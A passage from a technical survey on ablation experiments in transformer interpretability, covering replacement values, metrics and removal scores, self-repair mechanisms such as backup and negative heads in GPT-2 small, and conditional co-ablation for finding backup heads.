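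| Output on a random other prompt | What the prompts share, plus details of the other prompt | Normal by itself, but may clash with the rest | The behaviour is gone, when the other prompt's details have misled later components |
| Output on a matched corrupted prompt | Everything the two prompts share | Usually small | The component is irrelevant, when it carries something that both prompts contain |
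| Optimised constant | Nothing about the particular prompt | Unrestricted, but tuned to change the output least | The set is incomplete, when the constant has set off a mechanism that the intact model does not use |

Mean ablation can leave information about the answer in place if the reference prompts share a pattern that reveals it, which is why Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. If they had used ordinary prompts that all mentioned the right person first, the mean output of the S-inhibition heads would still steer the name movers away from the second name, which is enough to find "Mary". A researcher who ablated the S-inhibition heads this way might see the behaviour survive and wrongly conclude that it does not depend on them. Sentences with three different names have no repeated name to avoid, so the mean over them cannot reveal the answer.

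Patching in activations from a matched prompt can also leave too much information in place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example where a model must follow a Python variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. Their paired prompts differ in the variable's type but share its name. Part of the circuit copies the name to the end of the prompt, and patching in its output from the paired prompt puts the same name back, so this part looks unnecessary even though the model needs it.

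Other matched prompts supply the wrong answer. In Li and Subramani's version of the name task, the corrupted prompt swaps the two people. A name mover's output on that prompt favours "John", so patching it in removes support for "Mary" and adds support for "John".

Taking replacement values from real prompts does not guarantee normal activations either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows why with a geometric example. If normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside it. But combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside. Similarly, replacing one head's output while keeping the others can produce a combination that no prompt would.

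### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson reduce spoofing by searching for the least harmful constant. Let $f(x)$ be the intact model's output on prompt $x$, and $f_a(x)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$. Optimal ablation uses the value

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(f_a(x), f(x))\big]$$

where $D$ measures how different two outputs are. They start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

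No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm on average than the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can do less harm. The expected harm from a randomly resampled value is the average of the harm done by each constant it might be, which can't be lower than the harm done by the best constant.

On the name task, they ablated the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much harm as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. None of these replacements carries information about the prompt, so the extra harm must be spoofing. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero or mean ablation comes from the replacement value. The gap was much smaller for outputs from matched three-name prompts, with the best constant causing 89% as much harm.

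Spoofing is a bigger problem for knockouts than for tests of faithfulness. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation partly by arguing that abnormal activations harm performance much more often than they help. They were testing whether a small circuit could do a task with everything else ablated, so accidental harm would make their circuits look worse than they were. In a knockout, the researcher wants performance to fall, so accidental harm makes the knockout look more successful than it is. Optimal ablation is therefore a strict test of a knockout set, because it gives the rest of the model the best chance of keeping the behaviour.

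The method may be too strict because, as Li and Janson acknowledge, the constants may elicit mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since redundancy wastes computation, but GPT-2 small's backup heads give reason to doubt this. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each new set needs its own constants. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, reports that the method's running time becomes impractical as models grow.

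### How much the choice changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or only connections between them
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a run on a normal prompt or repair a run on a corrupted one
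- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two had made all the same choices.

They then retested the 26-head circuit for the name task, which had kept 87% of the full model's logit difference in the original paper. Depending on the combination of choices, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and ablating at every token lowered it. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Computing the mean from more three-name prompts raised the score.

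The ablation method can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program that reports, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head reads the input only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves that information and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes it and makes the connection essential. Both answers are correct because the two methods test different tasks, and only the task tested by zero ablation includes working out the position.

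The same applies to a knockout on the name task, where Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the task includes recognising that a name should come next, and mean ablation if the task is only to choose the right name. Someone who wants to stop GPT-2 small from telling Mary and John apart should therefore use mean ablation.

Later work found that ablation methods sometimes disagree widely and sometimes agree closely. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated its circuits using values from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of two circuits for a task involving Python documentation fell to 0.00, while a third model's circuit for the same task still scored 0.92. This pattern is consistent with circuits becoming more sensitive to the ablation method as more connections are cut. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studied low-resource languages, found that faithfulness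 varied more under zero ablation. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, zeroing every head outside one comparison set often preserved the most accuracy, yet zeroing the set itself did much less harm than zeroing the proposed circuit. Perhaps some of the heads outside the set had been interfering with the task.

Li and Subramani repeated their knockouts with zero and mean ablation across six tasks and five models. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the task was to infer from worked examples that every sum should be one too high. Whether the relevant heads were ablated with zeros, means or prompt-specific values, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%.

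The disagreements came mostly from tests of faithfulness, which ablate most of the model, while a knockout ablates a small part of it. Knockouts should therefore be less sensitive to the ablation method, but the choice can still matter. On Erramilli's prompts, switching between zero and mean ablation moved the result by about 0.4 logits with only three heads ablated. Methods can also disagree about a particular set despite a correlation of 0.97 across many tasks. An effect as large as the one on addition is likely to survive a change of method, but a loss of a few tenths of a logit may not.

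### What each measure can miss

For the median component, zeros did about nine times as much harm as the best constant. Yet on Erramilli's prompts, zeroing the name movers slightly raised the logit difference. These results are compatible because Li and Janson measured the change in the model's whole output, while Erramilli measured only the gap between two names. Five measures are common:

| Measure | Definition | Value if the model has no information about the names |
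|---|---|---|
| Two-choice accuracy | Share of prompts on which the right name scores higher than the wrong one | 50% |
| Top-1 accuracy | Share of prompts on which the right name scores higher than every other token | Near 0% |
| Logit difference | Average lead of the right name over the wrong one | 0 |
| Answer probability | Average probability of the right name | Near 0 |
| Divergence | Distance between the intact and ablated models' output probabilities | No fixed value |

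Two-choice accuracy can miss a great deal of damage, because it ignores any loss that leaves the right name ahead. As an illustration, suppose that GPT-2 small's logit differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.56, and that 99.3% of them are above zero. The standard deviation is then about 1.45. If an ablation lowers every logit difference by the same amount, accuracy changes as follows:

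| Fall in the mean | Mean logit difference | Two-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 99.3% |
| 5% | 3.38 | 99.0% |
| 50% | 1.78 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

The average logit difference can fall by half while the model still gets about nine prompts in ten right. Real logit differences need not follow this curve, but Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they altered the prompts instead of ablating heads. Adding a sentence that repeated the name "Mary" cut the average logit difference by 65%, from 3.55 to 1.23. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name 77% of the time, close to the 80% the curve would give.

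Top-1 accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, by falling to zero while much of the behaviour remains. Suppose that after an ablation the model gives "the" a probability of 31% on every prompt, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1%. Top-1 accuracy is zero because "Mary" never comes first. But "Mary" is still 30 times as probable as "John", a logit difference of 3.4, and sampling from the model will give the right name almost a third of the time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats a circuit as necessary if accuracy is close to zero without it, a criterion this example could meet. When it tests circuits on their own, it also reports how often the answer is among the top 5 or top 10 tokens. Doing the same after a knockout would show that "Mary" is still among the top 5.

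The logit difference can also mislead, because it ignores every token except the two names. If the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.3% and "John" to 0.01%, the logit difference would still be 3.4, although the model would hardly ever write either name. Answer probability would reveal the change, but it also moves for reasons unrelated to the choice between the names. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "John" again, the probability of "Mary" rose from 49% to 59%, while the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, so the extra probability must have come mainly from other tokens.

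Divergence takes every token into account and doesn't require a correct answer, so Gong and colleagues use a measure of this kind to look for backup heads without specifying the two names. But a large divergence may only mean that the ablation damaged the model's general language ability, so it cannot show on its own that the target behaviour is gone.

For the name task, the logit difference is the best main measure because it changes gradually and reflects the choice the circuit makes. Answer probability is a useful second measure because it shows whether the model would still write the name.

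### The removal score

A raw logit difference means little without the intact score and the floor. In the notation of the previous section, the removal score of a knockout set $S$ is

$$R(S) = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus S)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

The removal score is the fraction of the distance from the intact score to the floor that the ablation covers. It is 0 if the ablation leaves the score unchanged and 1 if the score reaches the floor. With a floor of zero, Gong and colleagues' knockout of the three name movers has a removal score of (2.57 − 2.29) / 2.57, or 0.11. Their knockout of all eleven heads has a removal score of 0.51.

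Some recent papers report the same quantity the other way round. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define a normalised completeness score, which is the part of the behaviour that remains after they ablate the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(S) = \frac{F(M \setminus S) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

The two numerators add up to $F(M) - F(\varnothing)$, so $R(S) = 1 - \text{completeness}(S)$. Despite its name, the completeness score is best when it is 0. The definition of a complete knockout set therefore simplifies to $|1 - R(S)| \le \varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.1, the removal score must lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

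The floor should be measured by ablating the whole pool with the same replacement method as the knockout. Assuming a floor of zero can cause large errors. If two-choice accuracy falls from 99.3% to 50%, the model is guessing and the removal score should be 1, but a floor of 0% would give about 0.5.

Comparing the measured floor with chance is a useful check on the experiment. If GPT-2 small still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one after a researcher ablates all 144 heads, the replacement values probably contain information about the answer.

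A score above 1 means the ablation has pushed the metric below the floor. For example, if the floor is 0, a fall in the logit difference from 3.56 to −3 gives a removal score of 1.84. Corrupted prompts that swap the two people are especially likely to cause this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes two ways to summarise faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. One rewards higher performance without limit, and the other penalises distance from the full model in either direction. A knockout needs a rule of the second kind, but one that penalises distance from the floor instead of from the full model.

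The score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the floor is zero and ablation changes the logit difference from 4 to 2 on one prompt and from 0.1 to 1 on another. Averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.05, so 73% of the behaviour remains. Dividing first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average to 525%. Miller and colleagues found that the order made a substantial difference for the name-task circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The removal score avoids this problem because $F$ is already an average over prompts.

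### What to report

A paper that reports a removal score should also report the three numbers used to calculate it: the intact score, the score after ablation and the floor. It should state the candidate pool, the token positions, the replacement value and, if that value is a mean, the number and type of reference prompts. It should also give the spread across prompts with the average, because the 26-head circuit matched the full model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts.

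It also helps to repeat the final knockout with a second replacement method. A researcher can use means over neutral prompts during the search, because they take little compute, and keep optimised constants for the final set. If the behaviour reaches the floor even with those constants, disruption is an unlikely explanation. If it reaches the floor only with zeros, the ablation may have broken something the behaviour relies on without removing the components that carry the answer.

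## What compensates for the removed components

When a behaviour survives an ablation, another head may have supplied the answer, a component that normally lowers the answer's score may have lowered it less, or the final normalisation may have enlarged the remaining signal. Only components that supply the answer need to be added to the knockout set.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the difference between two changes:

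$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in that head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it removes that contribution, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up 60% of the loss.

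The formula also works with the logit difference. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name movers in GPT-2 small, they removed a direct contribution of 2.52 but the logit difference fell by only 0.28, so self-repair was 2.24.

Self-repair can also be negative. If a head supports the right token and ablating it lowers that token's logit by more than the head's direct effect, later components must be working worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The S-inhibition heads would give this result, because they work mainly by changing where the name movers attend and write little to the output themselves. The formula therefore works for heads that write the answer, but it can't show whether anything has replaced an earlier head.

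To find out where the repair came from, a researcher can compare every later component's direct effect before and after the ablation, using the intact run's normalisation scale for both. Whatever these changes do not explain comes from the normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use this accounting on the name task:

$$D - H = R + B + N$$

The total repair is $D - H$, where $D$ is the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads and $H$ is the fall in the logit difference. It is the sum of $R$, the part that comes from heads suppressing the answer less; $B$, the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs; and $N$, the effect of the normalisation. When the ten heads that contributed most to the right name were zeroed in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. $B$ supplied 0.51 of this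 and $R$ supplied 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for $N$.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in whole layers of a 32-layer model built like DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and measured how much every layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer.

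In the worked examples in "The Hydra Effect", only one later attention layer, layer 20, contributed more after the ablation, while the others hardly changed. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, also lowered it less.

They then compared the direct effect of each ablated attention layer with the total change in the layers after it. The relationship was closest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below 1 for every layer after the thirteenth, so the repair was partial. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the repair restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage, but those layers had almost no direct effect to replace. The last layers had few components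 after them that could compensate.

Later attention layers contributed more to the repair when the ablated layer was early, whereas almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLPs.

Rushing and Nanda found that models also self-repair when a single head is ablated, and that this happens on ordinary text. They resampled each head of Pythia-1B, one at a time, over a million tokens of its training data, and tested several other models in the same way. Ablating many of the heads in later layers did less damage than their direct effects implied. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens, from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, such as 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the damage from ablating them. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor guide to what will happen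 on a particular prompt.

### Backup heads attend more to the answer

Backup heads in GPT-2 small copy the names they attend to, but the name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found evidence of this by combining the weights that produce a name mover's output with the weights that determine where later heads attend. The result implies that when a name mover copies a name, a backup head attends less to that name. Ablating the name mover removes this influence, so the backup head attends more to the answer, "Mary", and adds more to that name's score.

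It is less clear what signal in the name movers' output the backups detect, but it must lie mainly outside the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary". That direction was a natural candidate because it would indicate that another head had already supplied the answer. When McDougall and colleagues removed only that direction from the name movers' output before it reached the later heads' attention calculation, most of the backups' contributions barely changed.

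Ablation may also trigger backup heads indirectly. Gupta and colleagues removed the ablated heads' output from the input of selected backup heads but left it in place for the rest of the model. The backups did not increase their contribution, although they did after a full ablation. This suggests that the backups respond to changes in other components as well as, or instead of, the missing output itself.

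Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the response has a threshold. They moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps towards their outputs on the same sentence with the two names exchanged. If a head switches on when the name movers fail, its response should stay flat and then rise, whereas a head that already opposes them should respond in proportion to each step. Ten heads from the name-task circuit sit in layers 10 and 11, where this change can affect them. Seven of the ten responded roughly linearly, supporting the right name more as the name movers supported it less.

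Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, which is surprising because Gong and colleagues saw the contribution of 10.6 triple when they zeroed the name movers. One possible explanation is that exchanging the names changes which name the name movers write, while zeroing them also removes any sign that they have written a name. Head 10.6 might respond only when that sign is missing.

Two of the eight backup name movers, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in the layer before 10.0. Knocking out those three name movers therefore cannot change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. Any rise in their measured effect must come from the normalisation or from later components that process their output. They still belong in the knockout set if they support the right name, but "backup" is misleading for them.

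### Negative heads have less to suppress

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small perform what McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The negative head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes a better continuation such as "war" more likely.

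Copy suppression is the main function of head 10.7 on ordinary text as well as on the name task. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for a large sample of web text.

On the name task, ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after the ablation, and these two heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. That fits Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which heads outside the backup group supplied about half of the replacement.

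Head 10.7 also responded most strongly when Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the names, about seven times as strongly as the next head. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 came next. They are two of the backup heads whose behaviour Wang and colleagues could not explain, because they copy "John" at least as much as "Mary". Their response suggests that they partly counteract the name movers, much as the negative heads do.

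Reduced suppression can restore at most what suppression normally removes. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads normally lower the logit difference by 0.41, about 9% of its intact value, and ablating the ten main heads restored 0.32 of this. If the correct name still has a large lead after the ablation, something else must be supporting it.

Adding negative heads to the knockout set usually makes the behaviour harder to remove, because ablating them raises the right name's score. But a researcher should measure their contributions again after ablating the primary heads. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 then raised the right name's score, which makes it a candidate for the knockout set.

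The negative heads also compensate for one another. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, it weakens the prediction that would trigger head 11.10. Ablating 10.7 therefore leaves more for 11.10 to suppress, so testing either head alone can understate their combined effect.

### Late neurons erase less

MLPs can suppress an answer in the same way. Suppose a head adds $x$ to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, so the net contribution is $0.3x$. If a researcher zeroes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts $0.7x$. The logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the ablation stops a later component from erasing part of the answer.

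To look for erasing neurons, they ablated head 10.11, just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and examined the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the layer would have missed the erasing neuron.

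A few neurons can provide much of the compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But which neurons compensate varies with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out.

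Ahmad and colleagues found more consistent neurons on a narrower task, in which four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether a statement was true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried about half of the effect on the answer. They varied those neurons' signal and measured the response of 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights. Of these, 68 responded almost linearly, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main neurons.

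Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition, already present in the intact model, explains all self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda had concluded that a single simple explanation was unlikely. The newer evidence supports opposition as a common mechanism but does not establish that it is the only one. On one task, Ahmad and colleagues tested a selected group of directions, those associated with words for truth and falsity. On the name task, three of the ten reachable heads did not fit the pattern, although one of them, 11.10, did once the researchers also controlled 10.7.

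Ablating an erasing neuron, like ablating a negative head, would raise the answer's score. A knockout should therefore leave either one in place unless it starts to support the answer.

### The normalisation enlarges what is left

The scale $\sigma$ in the final normalisation grows with the length of the residual stream vector. Components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one often shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller $\sigma$, which enlarges every remaining contribution.

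If nothing else responds to the ablation, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the scales before and after the ablation. Take a token with a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02, the logit gains 0.2 from the enlargement and loses 0.51 with the head. The net loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

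Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, across many layers of the models they tested. The figure covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. They also capped the offset on each token at between 0% and 100%, because extreme values otherwise made the averages too erratic to use. They note that the 30% average could partly reflect rescaling that exceeded the head's whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens. The figure is therefore better evidence that the effect is substantial than an estimate of its typical size.

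Rescaling had a smaller effect in other experiments. On the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it could explain at most 4.5% of the later components' response. On the name task in GPT-2 XL, it never restored more than 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the damage once Gupta and colleagues had ablated more than about 140 heads. The choice of score may be one reason, because rescaling changes a score in proportion to its size. A factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

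The ablation method also affects how often the scale falls. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, it fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Only the normalisation could have caused this, because no other component came after the head. Rescaling may also partly explain why zeroing the name movers slightly raised the logit difference on Erramilli's prompts.

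Rescaling does not add any components to the knockout set. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation at its value in the intact model during the ablation, or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing is useful for diagnosis, but the final test should let the normalisation run, as it will whenever anyone uses the ablated model. Rescaling is unlikely to undo a complete knockout, because multiplying the logits by a positive number cannot reverse the order of two names or create a lead where there is none.

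### Reading the diagnosis

Comparing direct contributions before and after the ablation, with the normalisation scale held fixed, gives a first indication of what to do:

| Change after the ablation | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A small positive contribution grows | Backup head | Add it to the knockout set, or ablate something earlier that it depends on |
| A negative contribution shrinks towards zero | Negative head or erasing neuron | Leave it in place and look for what still supports the answer |
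| A negative contribution becomes positive | A suppressing component that now supports the answer | Test it as a candidate for the knockout set |
| The score is higher than the contributions imply | Normalisation | Freeze the scale, or use another ablation method |

To check that the behaviour depends on these changes, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the suspected components at their intact outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the eight backups. Gupta and colleagues ran this test on six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order. In each one they removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the right name, then prevented selected heads from responding:

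| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and negative heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

(A negative fall means that the logit difference rose.)

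The ablation slightly raised the logit difference in the three smaller models instead of lowering it. In the 410M and 1B models, most of the expected loss appeared only when the researchers also held the negative heads fixed, so reduced suppression by those heads accounted for most of the compensation. Larger models have less suppression to reduce. It normally lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model.

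The behaviour may be no easier to remove from a larger model, even if repair is weaker there. Preventing the backups from responding in the 12B model increased the loss by 0.30, although the net rise in the heads' direct contributions was only 0.07. Changes in opposite directions may have cancelled in the net figure, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. A researcher would also have many more backups to find, because it took 34 heads to supply at least 90% of the positive response in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model.

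### Why self-repair exists

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout would make spare components useful during training, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it, and McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, also trained without it. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it. None of these papers trained otherwise identical models with and without dropout to find out. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training alone might have a similar effect if its updates occasionally break a component.

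Redundancy can also arise in very small models. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to sort short lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Some components had large gradients, a common sign of importance, but ablating one of them lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye overstates the interaction by describing the joint loss as 14 times what the single ablations predict, because that ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss from one component, not with the sum of the separate losses. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points across ten training runs. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right, so several small errors could combine into a large loss without any component compensating for another. The experiment shows that single ablations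 can miss the importance of a group, but not which mechanism is responsible. Ye has not yet tested whether the pattern holds in pretrained language models.

Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation they call iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer's update tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can make the same correction, and the earliest one usually makes it. If a researcher ablates that head, the error remains and a later head corrects it instead.

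Several observations fit this account. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation, so this ability is not specific to ablation. They also move names on the name task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads reduce their own contribution when a researcher adds their output back into their input, as if its presence indicated that the task was already done. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium does this in proportion to the amount added.

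The account does not cover every case. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. In some circuits, each step depends on the one before, as when S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. These steps also don't look like repeated attempts at the same answer.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that layers often correct one another even when no component has been removed. The paper compared the outputs of different layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). Layers further apart did not show this opposition. In OLMo 7B, the pattern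 was absent 5% of the way through training and visible by 21%.

The opposition depends directly on the earlier layer. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer partly replaced it by writing in a similar direction. They propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this.

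This makes it more plausible that self-repair is a side effect of ordinary correction between layers, but it does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern, perhaps because of dropout. In the other models, the pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, whereas the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small are in the last quarter.

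A more sceptical explanation is that self-repair is an artefact of ablation. Ablation can create unnatural activations, and the model's response to them may have no function. Rescaling is a clear example, since it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. Even mean ablation can produce unusual values. Ahmad and colleagues found that in 40% of their sentence pairs, the mean for head 9.6 lay outside the range between the head's two natural values, one for each name.

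But self-repair cannot all be an artefact. On ordinary text, backup heads move names and negative heads suppress copied words, and adjacent layers correct each other in unmodified models. Ahmad and colleagues also saw later heads respond while the name movers' outputs stayed within their natural range. The best-supported explanation is that most self-repair comes from components doing their usual work on a changed input. Ablating the backup name movers is therefore likely to do some harm elsewhere, because GPT-2 small also uses them on text unrelated to the Mary and John prompts.

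## Finding the backups of a known primary set

A researcher who knows which components produce a behaviour still has to find the ones that replace them. In GPT-2 small the primary set is the three name movers, and any backups are among the other 141 heads.

### Repeating the search after the ablation

The obvious way to find backups is to ablate the primary components and repeat the search on the ablated model. Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers this way. The search finds components that matter in the ablated model, but it doesn't show whether they took over from the primary components or were needed all along. Wang and colleagues also found S-inhibition heads, which they could set aside only because they had already worked out what those heads did.

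Telling backups apart from heads that always matter can be useful even when the goal is only to remove the behaviour. Ablating either kind should weaken it, but heads that always matter often serve other tasks too. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads by how much ablating each one changed the output once the name movers were gone. Only one of the top eight was a known backup. Ablating those eight along with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as ablating the known backups did.

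### Conditional co-ablation

To separate the two kinds of head, Gong and colleagues measure every candidate twice. They call the method conditional co-ablation:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate by itself and measure how far the logits move.
3. Ablate all the primary components together and record the new logits.
4. Keep the primary components ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and measure how far the logits move from those in step 3.
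5. Subtract the step 2 measurement from the step 4 measurement, and rank the candidates by the difference.

Let $z_A$ be the logits after ablating the components in $A$, so that $z_\varnothing$ are the intact logits. For a primary set $S$ and a candidate $u$, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

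$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$. This is the variance of the change, weighted towards tokens that the model considers likely. Moving every logit by the same amount counts as no change, because it leaves the probabilities as they were.

The following made-up values of $\mathcal{E}$ show what the subtraction does:

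| Candidate | Effect with primaries present | Effect with primaries ablated | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always important | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search of the intact model uses only the first column, where the backup and the irrelevant component look the same. A repeated search uses only the second column, where the component that was always important ranks above the backup. Ranking components by the difference between the two columns puts the backup first.

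The subtraction can rank a component that was already important above a dormant backup, because $\mathcal{E}$ squares the changes. If an important component's effect grows from 3 logits to 3.5, its score rises by 12.25 − 9 = 3.25. A dormant backup whose effect grows from 0 to 1.5 gains only 2.25. Dividing the second measurement by the first would avoid this problem, but the ratio is unstable when the first measurement is close to zero, as it is for a dormant backup.

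Besides the intact run, the method takes two runs over the prompts for each candidate and one with only the primary components ablated, or 283 runs for 141 candidates. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, Gong and colleagues needed about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### What the intact model cannot reveal

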